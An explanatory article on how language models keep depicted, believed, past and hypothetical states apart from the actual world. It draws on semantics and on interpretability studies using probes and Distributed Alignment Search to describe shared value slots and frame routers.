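# How language models represent depicted, quoted and fictional states relative to the actual world

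## What it means for a statement to hold in a picture, a report or a story

Language models learn from very large amounts of text to continue a text one piece at a time. Much of that text describes things that are not true. Novels, forecasts, witness statements, old newspapers and accounts of other people's mistakes all contain ordinary declarative sentences, and a reader who took every one as a fact about the present world would soon hold many contradictory beliefs. A person or program that answers questions from text has to keep track of where each statement holds, for example in the present world or only in a novel.

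Suppose a cup is actually blue, a painting shows it as green, and Anna, who saw it in bad light, believes it is red. These three colours don't contradict each other, because each belongs to a different context, or *frame*. A frame can be the actual world, a picture, a story, a belief, a past time, a hypothesis, or anything else in which a text presents a statement as holding. The *reality frame* covers what the text presents as actually true. It is usually the default, so most people would answer "blue" if asked "What colour is the cup?", although the question doesn't exclude the painting.

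Many ordinary phrases open a frame. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) wrote test sentences for language models about cups, cats and houses, with nine kinds of opening: a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, "if things were different", "possibly", and reported speech. They call the contexts "spaces", a term from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier. Fauconnier uses "frame" differently, to mean a familiar package of knowledge, such as how buying and selling works.

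### Asserting a claim and merely presenting it

The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." The speaker asserts the whole conditional but not "it is raining", although those words have the same content as they would in a weather report. They lack only the force of assertion, which François Recanati describes as connecting a content with the actual world. Some contents are true at one time and false at another, so Peter Pagin adds that asserting such a content applies it to the actual world at a particular time, normally the present. In terms of frames, a plain assertion places its content in the reality frame, now. Other uses of the same words place it somewhere else or leave it unplaced.

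| Act | Example | What a reader may infer about the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting | The cup is green. | The cup is green, if the writer is reliable. |
| Quoting | Ben said, "The cup is green." | Ben uttered those words. The colour is open. |
| Reporting | Ben said that the cup is green. | Ben made that claim, in whatever words. The colour is open. |
| Depicting | In the painting, the cup is green. | There is a painting with a green cup in it. The real cup may be any colour. |
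| Imagining | Anna imagines that the cup is green. | Something about Anna, and nothing about the cup's colour. |
| Supposing | Suppose that the cup is green. | Nothing about the colour. The writer wants to work out what would follow. |

According to *Pragmatics*, a linguistics textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, an assertion commits the speaker to a claim and puts the question of whether it is true up for discussion. The claim joins the common ground of the conversation only once the others agree, so even the first row is conditional. Ben's words can still be evidence in the second and third rows, which are marked "open". If Ben is careful about colours, his saying that the cup is green is a reason to think it is. But the reader has to make that inference, because the writer has not vouched for the claim.

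Unlike a report, a direct quotation preserves the exact words, so replacing a word with a synonym can make the sentence false. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but the same sentence about "unmarried man" is false. Philosophers say that the first sentence *mentions* the word "bachelor", whereas ordinary talk about bachelors *uses* it. Newspapers constantly combine use and mention. In the sentence "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the quoted words convey both what Quine claimed and how he put it. Quotation marks are an unreliable signal of quotation, because writers sometimes use italics or indentation instead and speech often has no equivalent.

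A report of somebody's state of mind can also convey something about the actual world. "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" looks like a report on Martha's feelings, but a reader also learns from it that she drank the home brew, and learns the same from "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew". Surviving negation in this way is the standard test for a *presupposition*, something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. "Know" behaves similarly. Linguists call such verbs *factive* because they present the clause that follows as true, whereas "believe" and "say" are non-factive. Whether a reader can set aside what is inside a report of somebody's state of mind therefore depends on the verb.

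People draw inferences within what they imagine. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) recounts, children held a pretend tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, they took that cup to be empty and the others to be still full. They applied the ordinary rules about liquids to the pretend tea, but did not expect the real table to be wet. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this *quarantining*: events in the imagined episode have effects only inside it. Quarantine sometimes fails, which Gendler calls *contagion*, as when a person who has imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door. Supposing is usually a more limited exercise, in which someone takes up a claim to reason through its consequences, and philosophers disagree on whether it is a kind of imagining. In both cases, a reader must draw the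 right conclusions inside the frame and keep them there, and may do one well and the other badly.

### Two accounts of what frames are

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that borrows its methods from logic, explains the meaning of a sentence by its truth conditions. Evans and Green (2006), in *Meaning construction*, describe these as the state of affairs that would have to exist for the sentence to be true. For "the cup is green" one needs only the world as it is. "Possibly the cup is green" needs something more, and the usual addition is a set of *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might be. PhilPapers' *Semantics for Modal Logic* gives the two basic clauses, in which A is any sentence and w any world:

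- "Necessarily A" is true at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w.
- "Possibly A" is true at w if and only if A is true at some world accessible from w.

The meaning of the first clause depends on which worlds count as "accessible". If the clause is read as "Anna knows that A", the accessible worlds are those that her knowledge does not exclude. The actual world is always among them, since nobody can know a falsehood. So if the cup is red at every accessible world, it is red in fact, and the step from "Anna knows that A" to "A" is valid. If the clause is read as "Anna believes that A", the accessible worlds are those that fit her beliefs. These exclude the actual world whenever she is mistaken, so the step is no longer valid. For tense, the points are times and the relation between them is "earlier than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* describes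 a family of related systems, with separate logics for belief, time and obligation.

Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses this stock example to illustrate *referential opacity*, in which swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a belief report is true. Swapping names does not usually have this effect in statements about what is merely possible or past, which is one reason formal accounts treat belief as a special case.

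Fauconnier starts with what people do as they follow a conversation. In *Mental Spaces*, he defines mental spaces as "very partial assemblies constructed as we think and talk". His example is a scene of someone climbing Mount Rainier in 2001. A speaker can use that scene to report a past event, consider what would have happened if the climb had taken place, state what Max believes, describe a photograph or summarise a novel. On Fauconnier's account, the listener does the same thing each time. A phrase such as "Max believes" or "in this picture", which he calls a *space builder*, prompts the listener to open a new space, put the scene into it, and link the people and objects there to their counterparts in the earlier space.

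Fauconnier works through a short story in which Achilles is chasing a tortoise. The base space contains the two of them and the chase. "He thinks" opens a belief space, in which the tortoise's counterpart is slow, and "will" opens a future space under that one, in which Achilles catches it. The next sentence returns to the base and makes the tortoise fast, with "but" signaling that the base differs from the belief. "If the tortoise had been slow" opens a counterfactual space. "Maybe the tortoise is really a hare" opens a space of possibility, where "the tortoise" refers to an animal that is a hare in that space. His *Access Principle* permits this, because it lets a name or description of a thing in one space identify its counterpart in another. He derives referential opacity from the same principle, and holds that the ambiguities people associate with belief reports also occur with times,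 films and counterfactuals.

A possible world settles every detail, including the weight of the cup, but a mental space contains only what the speaker has put there and what carries over by default from the parent space. For example, "Maybe Romeo is in love with Juliet" opens a space in which the two keep their names. If the conversation has just been about how much Romeo dislikes Juliet, the dislike does not carry over, because it contradicts what the speaker has explicitly put in the new space.

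The two accounts disagree more about what is basic than about the facts of language. Formal semantics also has a common template, evaluation at some point other than the actual present, and Fauconnier's theory doesn't require a belief and a memory to support the same conclusions. In a language model, though, the difference can be tested. Either the model uses the same machinery to separate the painted green and Anna's red from the actual blue, or it has different machinery for pictures and beliefs. Steele and colleagues designed their experiments around this question. They rightly add that an answer would concern the format in which models represent such things and would not change the semantics of English.

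### Looking inside a model

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes an update and adds it to them. Qwen2.5-3B, the small open model that Steele and colleagues mainly studied, has 36 layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the word "cup" can therefore contain information about a painting mentioned two sentences before. A token's vector at a given layer is its *activation* at that layer. The model uses the last token's final activation to compute a score for every possible next token.

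A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off these activations. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B texts that state a cup's real colour and its colour in a painting, in either order, and end with "Consider the cup". They trained one probe to read the real colour at the final word and another to read the painted colour there. On new texts, the probes were right 96 and 94 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four colours. When they shuffled the colour labels as a control, accuracy fell to chance.

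So both colours are present, but this doesn't show that the model has attached them to the cup. A second control in the same paper added another object, such as a bowl, with its own real and painted colours. At the word "cup", the probes could read the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's. The cup's advantage was 0.07 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.09 in another small model, Pythia-2.8b, and it shrank to about zero within sixteen sentences of filler. An activation holds a lot of incidental information, and a probe can find something there that the later layers never use.

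An *interchange intervention* tests for use. The experimenter runs the model on one text, the donor, and saves an activation. Then the model processes a second text, the target, and partway through the experimenter overwrites the corresponding activation with the donor's, in whole or in part. If the answer changes to the one that fits the donor, the copied part carried something that the model uses. To copy only a part, one picks *k* directions in the activation space, as the columns of a matrix R with perpendicular columns of length one, and replaces the target activation *t* with

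*t* + R Rᵀ (*d* − *t*),

where *d* is the donor activation. Along the chosen directions the target now matches the donor, and everywhere else it is as before.

The choice of directions matters a great deal. Steele and colleagues first tried the obvious one, the difference between the average activations for painted and for real colours. Copying along it moved the answer to the painted colour in 58 percent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. They then used Distributed Alignment Search, which trains the direction while keeping the model itself frozen. One trained direction reached 88 percent in the same run, and four reached 100 percent. The risk is that a flexible enough search can make almost any network appear to follow almost any procedure. Steele and colleagues limit this risk by allowing only linear directions, counting only the margin over random ones, and checking whether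 the trained directions also work on tasks they weren't trained for. I find the last check the most convincing.

The last check is the most persuasive, because we would not expect a direction that depends only on a quirk of one task to work on another.

Interventions also require access to the activations, which outsiders do not have when a company offers its largest models only through an online interface. Outside researchers therefore study mechanisms in open models, often small ones, and mostly rely on answers alone to study the largest systems.

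### What the text supplies and what training has stored

Activations last only while the model is processing a text. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. The cup's blue, green and red come from the text, while the information that cups hold coffee and break on stone floors comes from the weights. Fauconnier draws a similar distinction for people. On his account, they build spaces in working memory, partly from structures in long-term memory, and can come to store a much-used space permanently. The parallel is loose, because text from a conversation does not enter a model's weights unless somebody later trains the model on it.

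Answering even simple questions about Anna and the cup takes several operations. The model has to recognise that "Anna believes" opens a frame and detect where that frame ends, which English often leaves unmarked. It has to store red as the cup's colour in that frame while retaining blue as the actual colour. It then has to select the frame that a question is about. (Steele and colleagues assign storage and selection to separate parts of the activations, a value slot and a router.) If the question is whether Anna expects the cup to break when it falls, the text doesn't give the answer, so the model must use background knowledge, except where Anna's beliefs contradict it. And if Ben repaints the cup yellow while Anna is away, the model must update the colour in the reality frame but keep it red in Anna's.

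Training adds one more requirement, because the model has to learn the label "in the painting" together with the colour. Suppose a developer trains a model on an exhibition catalogue that repeatedly describes the green cup in the painting. The weights change to make those sentences more probable. Ideally, the model then associates green with the painted cup and still answers "blue" when someone asks about the real one. But even a model that interprets every page of the catalogue correctly can learn the colour without the label.

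## How a model stores two values for one thing and picks the one asked about

A model reading a text has the colour and its label in the same text and only needs to keep them together until a question comes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The two sentences come in random order. The text then ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", which a capable model completes with "blue", "red" and "red" respectively.

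Researchers first worked out how a model links a thing to its value in texts where each thing has only one value.

### Tying a value to the right thing

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model's weights contain the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the model has to represent that link in its activations.

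Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair an arbitrary marker, a *binding ID*, and adds it at both the name and the country. Write f(Bob) and f(Thailand) for the vectors that represent the two words, and b(*k*) and b′(*k*) for the name and country versions of the marker for pair number *k*. The activations are then roughly:

- at the name: f(Bob) + b(*k*)
- at the country: f(Thailand) + b′(*k*)

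When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching marker.

If the markers add in this way, adding and subtracting the difference between them should swap the two people's countries. To estimate that difference, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the results over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. In LLaMA-30B, they then added the difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second. The model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Measured against the original text, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Switching the markers on the names as well restored the original pairs, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

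Markers from one task also work in another. In a version of the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, markers from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own markers. The effect was stronger in larger models. But models don't always use these markers, and Feng and Steinhardt describe a question-answering task that a model solves by a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in nine models, retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models depend more on two other mechanisms.

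Binding IDs can keep the cup's colours separate from a bowl's, but they don't distinguish blue from red in Anna's case, because both colours belong to the cup.

### Looking back at what a character saw

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models track who knows what in a story. In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If that character neither filled the container nor saw it filled, the correct answer is "unknown". Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

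This model assigns each character, container and drink an *ordering ID* that encodes whether it came first or second among its kind. It also copies the IDs for Carla and the cup into the activation at "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same IDs to the final token. Attention heads match the two sets of copies and bring back the information stored with the earlier set, much as a program follows a pointer to a memory address. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The model uses one lookback to find the ordering ID of the right drink ("the second drink"), then another to fetch the word "coffee".

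An interchange intervention supports this two-step account. The answer to the target story was "coffee", its second drink. The donor story had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order, so its answer, "tea", was its first drink. When the researchers copied the donor's activation at the final token after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those earlier layers, the activation evidently contained something like "the first drink" rather than a specific drink, and the first drink in the target story was beer.

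The model uses another lookback when the text states that Bob can observe Carla. Between layers 24 and 31, the tokens of the question retrieve information from that sentence, which lets the model answer questions about what Bob learned by watching. The retrieved information may be Carla's ordering ID, but Prakash and colleagues point out that stories with two characters aren't enough to establish this. They found the same overall pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the account covers only how the model succeeds.

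In these stories each container holds one thing, and the model either names it or answers "unknown", but Anna's cup has two competing colours. The model can't use an ordering ID to determine which colour is real, because the sentence about reality may come first or second.

### Searching for the part that controls an answer

To find where a model separates the two colours, Steele and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method and explain the need for it with a toy network. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

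h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (0, 1) and wants to change only the first input to 1, by copying from a run on (1, 1). The result should be "true". Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". This fails because the network spreads the first input over both neurons. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, one coordinate equals the first input exactly, and copying that coordinate gives the right output.

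Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance, so the search has to learn it:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token and a number of directions *k*. Together the directions span a *subspace*, a low-dimensional part of the activation space.
2. The researcher pairs a target text with a donor text and writes down the answer *y* that the model should give if the hypothesis is right. In a search for the stored colour, *y* is the donor's colour.
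3. The program runs both texts and copies the donor's activation into the target along the *k* directions only.
4. It computes the probability that the model now gives to *y*, and adjusts the directions to increase it. The weights of the model stay fixed.
5. The researcher tests the finished subspace on pairs that the search did not use.

With R as the matrix of directions, the search minimises the loss

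L(R) = − Σ log p(*y* | target text, with the part along R copied from the donor),

where the sum runs over all training pairs.

Steele and colleagues again subtract the effect of a random subspace. They then measure *transfer*, which is a subspace's effect on a kind of question it was not trained for, divided by its effect on the kind it was trained for. For example, if a subspace trained on questions about Anna changes all of those answers and 90 percent of the answers about the real cup, and a random subspace changes none, the transfer is 0.90.

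### One slot for both colours

A subspace trained to change a model's answer about Anna's belief changed that answer and the answer about the real cup almost equally. It should have had little effect on the answer about the real cup if the model stored Anna's belief that the cup is blue in a place reserved for beliefs.

| Model | Correct about Anna | Correct about the real cup | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
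| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The floor was about 0.03. Steele and colleagues summarise the transfer as 89 to 95 percent, which slightly overstates the result for OLMo-2, where transfer was 0.89 from belief to reality but 0.85 in the other direction. They repeated the search at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model, and transfer stayed between 0.80 and 0.97. Replacing the colours with materials in Qwen2.5-14B gave a transfer of 0.94, so the result doesn't depend on colour words.

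They call this subspace the *value slot*. It holds an attributed value, and copying along it changes the value in whichever frame the question is about. The slot is a set of directions in a continuous space rather than a fixed container, and the model rereads the value from the text when a question requires it.

### Routers at the question

Because the slot works the same way for both frames, Steele and colleagues looked for the separation at the final token of the question. Their donor was a separate text, an *anchor*, which attributes to someone a belief about a different object and colour, such as Ben's belief that the bowl is green. They trained a subspace at the final token and copied the anchor's activation in that subspace into the unmarked question, "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red".

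If the copied part contained a colour, the model should answer "green", the anchor's colour. If it contained only an instruction to read out the belief, the model should answer "blue", which appears nowhere in the anchor. The answer switched to the believed colour in every test case and never to the anchor's colour. With an anchor about reality, answers that would have been the believed colour switched to the true one, again in every case. The results were the same in the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, with 90 test items for each.

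Steele and colleagues call a subspace that works this way a *router*. The belief router and the reality router are nearly perpendicular. Using one in place of the other achieved at most 28 percent of the effect, below the 30 percent limit the researchers set before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 experiments. The model therefore doesn't seem to represent belief and reality as opposite ends of a single scale. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model in which the researchers tried this, so it does more than detect one verb.

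Copying something in shows only that a model *can* respond to it, so Steele and colleagues removed the routers to check whether a model uses them when nobody interferes. They replaced the activation *h* with *h* − R Rᵀ*h*, which deletes the part along the router's directions and leaves the rest. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 0.956 to 0.000 on questions about the belief and from 1.000 to 0.022 on questions about reality. Removing a router that belonged to the other position, or a random subspace of the same size, changed accuracy by less than 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B was much less accurate to begin with, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.60 to 0.00 on belief questions and from 0.77 to 0.02 on reality questions.

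### Beliefs the text states and beliefs the model infers

"Anna believes the cup is blue" states the belief directly. More often, a reader has to infer what someone believes. In another set of texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. To complete "Carol thinks the cup is", the model has to work out which colour Carol saw.

Inferred and stated beliefs depend on different parts of the text. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the inferred belief switched to the other colour in 99 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5 percent in Mistral-7B. When they added a sentence about who saw whom to a text that states the belief outright, the answer stayed the same in every case in both Qwen models and in 95 percent of cases in Mistral. This is sensible, because a reader who is told what someone believes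 doesn't need to work it out from what that person saw.

Yet models store stated and inferred beliefs in much the same place. In the untuned base models, a subspace trained on either kind of belief also controlled the other, with transfer between 0.74 and 0.97. The two subspaces had eight dimensions each and shared about three. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model fills the value slot in two ways, directly from the text or through a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe. The evidence for the lookback is indirect, because the study changed the text and did not trace the inference through the layers. Instruction tuning also made the overlap less even. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer fell to 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs but was 0.89 in the other direction.

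Sometimes a stated belief and what the believer later sees lead to different answers. In 80 tests on GPT-4o-mini, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then said that somebody painted the object another colour. The model reported the new colour 91 percent of the time when the character could see this happen, and kept the old one 84 percent of the time when the character could not. If the text restated the original belief after the repainting, the model always reported that belief. OpenAI does not release the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same slot is responsible.

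A belief about another belief seems to reuse the slot for ordinary beliefs. When a text describes what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the subspace for ordinary beliefs almost completely controls the answer. But the nested frame has its own router. Steele and colleagues tested the slot and the router in one model each and treat both results as preliminary.

### Model size and the default to reality

The smallest models, with around 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), could not reliably work out what Carol saw. Pythia-2.8b mostly repeated the last colour in the text, and its accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw acted first. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87, but its accuracy differed by 0.28 depending on the order of the painters, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5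 made no errors.

The ability seems to appear between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but for some tasks this partly depends on how the model is prompted. With four solved examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.87 on the painting task regardless of order. On texts that set a belief against reality, four examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 0.95, but the smaller model learned to answer by the order of the sentences instead. So the smaller model could attribute a colour to Carol, but it could not keep track of both a believed and a real colour.

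The gap between a model's performance and its ability is even larger for questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9 percent of these questions correctly as a base model and 94 percent after instruction training. However, the base model reached 99 percent when the prompt told it to work out Ben's belief first, and then Anna's view of it. Since the base model could already carry out these steps, instruction training probably taught it when to use them.

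When the question names no frame, models usually answer with the real colour. After the text about Anna, they completed "The cup is" with the real colour in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. On false-belief questions with two possible colours, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing, because it tended to give the real colour even when asked about the mistaken one.

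The internal basis of this default is unclear. In the larger Qwen base model, the belief router could produce 0.16 of the reality router's effect, while the reality router could produce only 0.01 of the belief router's. This could be a sign that reality is the base setting, but Mistral and OLMo-2 have the same default in their answers without this asymmetry. The test texts also label the real colour with the words "in reality". Ordinary prose rarely does, so a model reading it has to recognise the reality frame without that label.

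### Does the model really work this way?

Although the slot has no frame tag, the frame is present at the same token as the value. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe was right every time, in every layer from 1 to 28. The frame information lies outside the directions that the search found, and copying along those directions does not change which frame the model reads.

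Something at the colour words must distinguish Anna's blue from the real red, or a router could not select between them. On the lookback account, the information about the frame might act as an address, the router as the pointer that matches it, and the colour as the content that the model retrieves. Steele and colleagues consider a version of this idea but have not tested it. They changed part of the activation at the final token of the question, but a proper test would have to examine how attention heads match the question to the earlier words.

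*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to the method. Distributed Alignment Search allows only rotations. The paper proves that if the search allowed any reversible function, however complicated, it could match *any* algorithm to *any* network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The key assumption is that a layer's activations still determine the input completely. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted function can use this information to compute the algorithm's answer, then produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher would then credit the network with a computation that the function performed.

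Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences such as one in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana and the model has to supply Juana's name. With flexible functions, they perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. With rotations, the match was near-perfect only after training had finished. However, the flexible functions did poorly on test sentences containing names that were absent from the search.

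Steele and colleagues reply by pointing to the safeguards described earlier: linear directions, a random floor and transfer to questions outside the search. They also cite the separation of the two routers and the experiment in which the model stopped answering correctly after they removed a router.

The removal experiment is the best of these replies, because deleting a part that the model never used should have done no harm. Restricting the search to linear subspaces helps but is not a guarantee. Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, which suggests that the search had learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues saw a hint of this too. Their search achieved nothing in small untrained networks but had some success in very wide ones, which had more random structure to exploit. Random directions are also a lenient control,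 because they have not been optimised for the result as a trained subspace has. A stricter control would run the whole search on an untrained copy of the same language model.

Researchers can also find a real subspace but be wrong about what it represents. Geiger and colleagues found one that appeared to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A further search split it almost perfectly into two parts that only represented the identities of the two words. The tests with other verbs and with anchors about other objects make a similar mistake about the routers less likely, but they cover a small range of language.

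Most of the remaining doubts concern the range of texts and models tested. The texts are a sentence or two long, follow a few templates, and use only a few colours. The interventions on Anna's cup were done on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the researchers' accuracy requirements in only one of five samples of texts, while the larger model met them in all five. Transfer in the smaller models still stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 across all five samples.

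One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying from a belief anchor into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. The researchers attribute this to anchors that produce slightly unnatural activations. The control was uninformative in Mistral because the router did hardly better than random directions.

The evidence for the slot and the routers also comes from one group of three people, who wrote both this paper and the companion study of pictures, times and hypotheticals in July 2026. Prakash and colleagues worked separately with much larger models and likewise found that the final token holds a reference to the answer before it holds the answer. But their stories never give one container two contents, so the results can't show whether those models would use the same slot for a believed drink and a real one.

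## Whether beliefs, pictures, times and hypotheticals share one mechanism

The experiments on Anna's cup compared only belief with reality. Models might use the same slot and routers for a colour in a picture, yesterday's colour or a possible colour, or they might use separate mechanisms. Steele and colleagues investigated this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the companion to their study of belief. They worked mainly with three small models from unrelated families: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

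### Nine ways of opening a frame

Each test text gives a thing one colour in reality and another in one of the nine frames listed earlier, such as a painting, yesterday or a hypothesis ("If things were different, the book would be red"). The two sentences come in random order, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the colour it read last. The colours are also arbitrary, so general knowledge about the things described doesn't help. The *Mental Spaces Corpus*, a set of similar texts that Steele published in 2026, includes a girl who is green in reality and blue in a painting.

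For all nine frames, a linear probe at a later mention of the thing read its colour in that frame with an accuracy of 0.89–0.95, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Accuracy was still at least 0.15 above guessing when the sentence about the frame was not the most recent one. The researchers then gave each frame four different wordings. Accuracy fell to 0.69–0.84 for the colour in the frame and 0.55–0.89 for the real colour, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.25–0.27. The original probes had evidently relied partly on fixed sentence patterns, but the colours were still readable without them.

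The activations also contain a marker for the frame itself, which depends very little on what the text is about. A probe trained to tell painting from reality at the word "cup" was right 88 to 100 percent of the time at the word "bowl". Another probe distinguished film from reality in texts that described hair, wealth, height, material and size but no colours. On properties absent from its training data, it was right 83 percent of the time in Qwen and 89 percent in Pythia.

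The marker seems to combine with the thing by simple addition. If h(E, S) is the activation at a mention of thing E in frame S, then roughly

h(E, S) ≈ m + e(E) + s(S),

where m is an overall average, e depends only on the thing and s only on the frame. This sum accounts for 92 to 95 percent of the variation across the three models. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs add to a name in a similar way, but they mark which pair a word belongs to, whereas s marks the frame.

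The vector s differs from frame to frame. One shared component made up about 40 percent of the variation among the directions that lead from reality to each of the other frames, and describing all the directions took four or five dimensions. A probe trained on one frame recognised another only about 60 percent of the time in Qwen and Pythia and 76 percent in Falcon3, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Judging by the probes alone, the frames have something in common but are far from identical.

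### Training on one frame and testing on another

Since probes can't show what a model uses, Steele and colleagues turned to Distributed Alignment Search, which finds directions that control an answer. The experiment had these steps:

1. They trained a subspace of eight directions, at the point of the question, to change the answer to the colour in one kind of frame, such as a hypothesis.
2. They applied the same subspace, with no further training, to texts about other frames, such as "Alice believes the flower is green". They counted how often the answer changed to the colour in that frame.
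3. They did the same with a random subspace of eight directions.
4. They repeated the procedure with a different kind of frame for training, covering five kinds in all: hypothesis, possibility, time, belief and fiction.

They summarised the results in a *transfer index*:

transfer index = (cross-type − random) / (within-type − random)

"Within-type" is the rate at which the subspace changes answers about the frame it was trained on, and "cross-type" is its rate for other frames. An index of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one on other frames, and 1 means it works as well on them as on its own. For example, values from the reported range of 0.83 for cross-type, 0.37 for random and 1.00 for within-type give an index of (0.83 − 0.37) / (1.00 − 0.37), or about 0.73. Subtracting the random rate matters because random subspaces changed 28 to 38 percent of the answers.

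In all three models, the within-type rate was 1.00.

| Model | Transfer index | Lowest and highest of three runs | Cross-type rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882 to 0.889 | 0.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662 to 0.741 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a single mechanism. All three models pass on average, but Falcon3 only just does, and both Falcon3 and Qwen fell below 0.7 in at least one run. The result is clearly better than chance, but two of the three models would have failed a slightly stricter threshold.

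Four directions worked nearly as well as eight. With only two, the index dropped by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia but did not drop in Falcon3. Steele and colleagues also found that a subspace trained on the past worked for the future, which was not among the original nine frames. In a single run per model, it changed 81 to 90 percent of the answers, compared with 27 to 33 percent for random subspaces. Paintings were the one consistent exception, since in all three models subspaces trained on them transferred less well to other frames than subspaces trained on anything else.

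In this experiment, a subspace that copied a colour from the donor text, instead of selecting a frame, would also transfer between frames if they share a value slot. Steele and colleagues checked for this with paintings by using a donor whose colour differed from the target's. In three sizes of Qwen model, the answer changed to the painted colour in the target text, and the donor's colour appeared at most 13 percent of the time. The case for a shared router would be much stronger if the same check gave similar results for every pair of frames, such as hypothesis and belief.

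The models are a bigger concern, because Steele and colleagues found in their study of belief that Qwen2.5-3B could not reliably distinguish a believed colour from a real one, even with solved examples in the prompt. The transfer experiment shows that one subspace can steer this model's answers about several frames, but it is weaker evidence of how a model that separates the frames correctly does so, because the full comparison covers only the three small models.

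### Why reality can still have its own router

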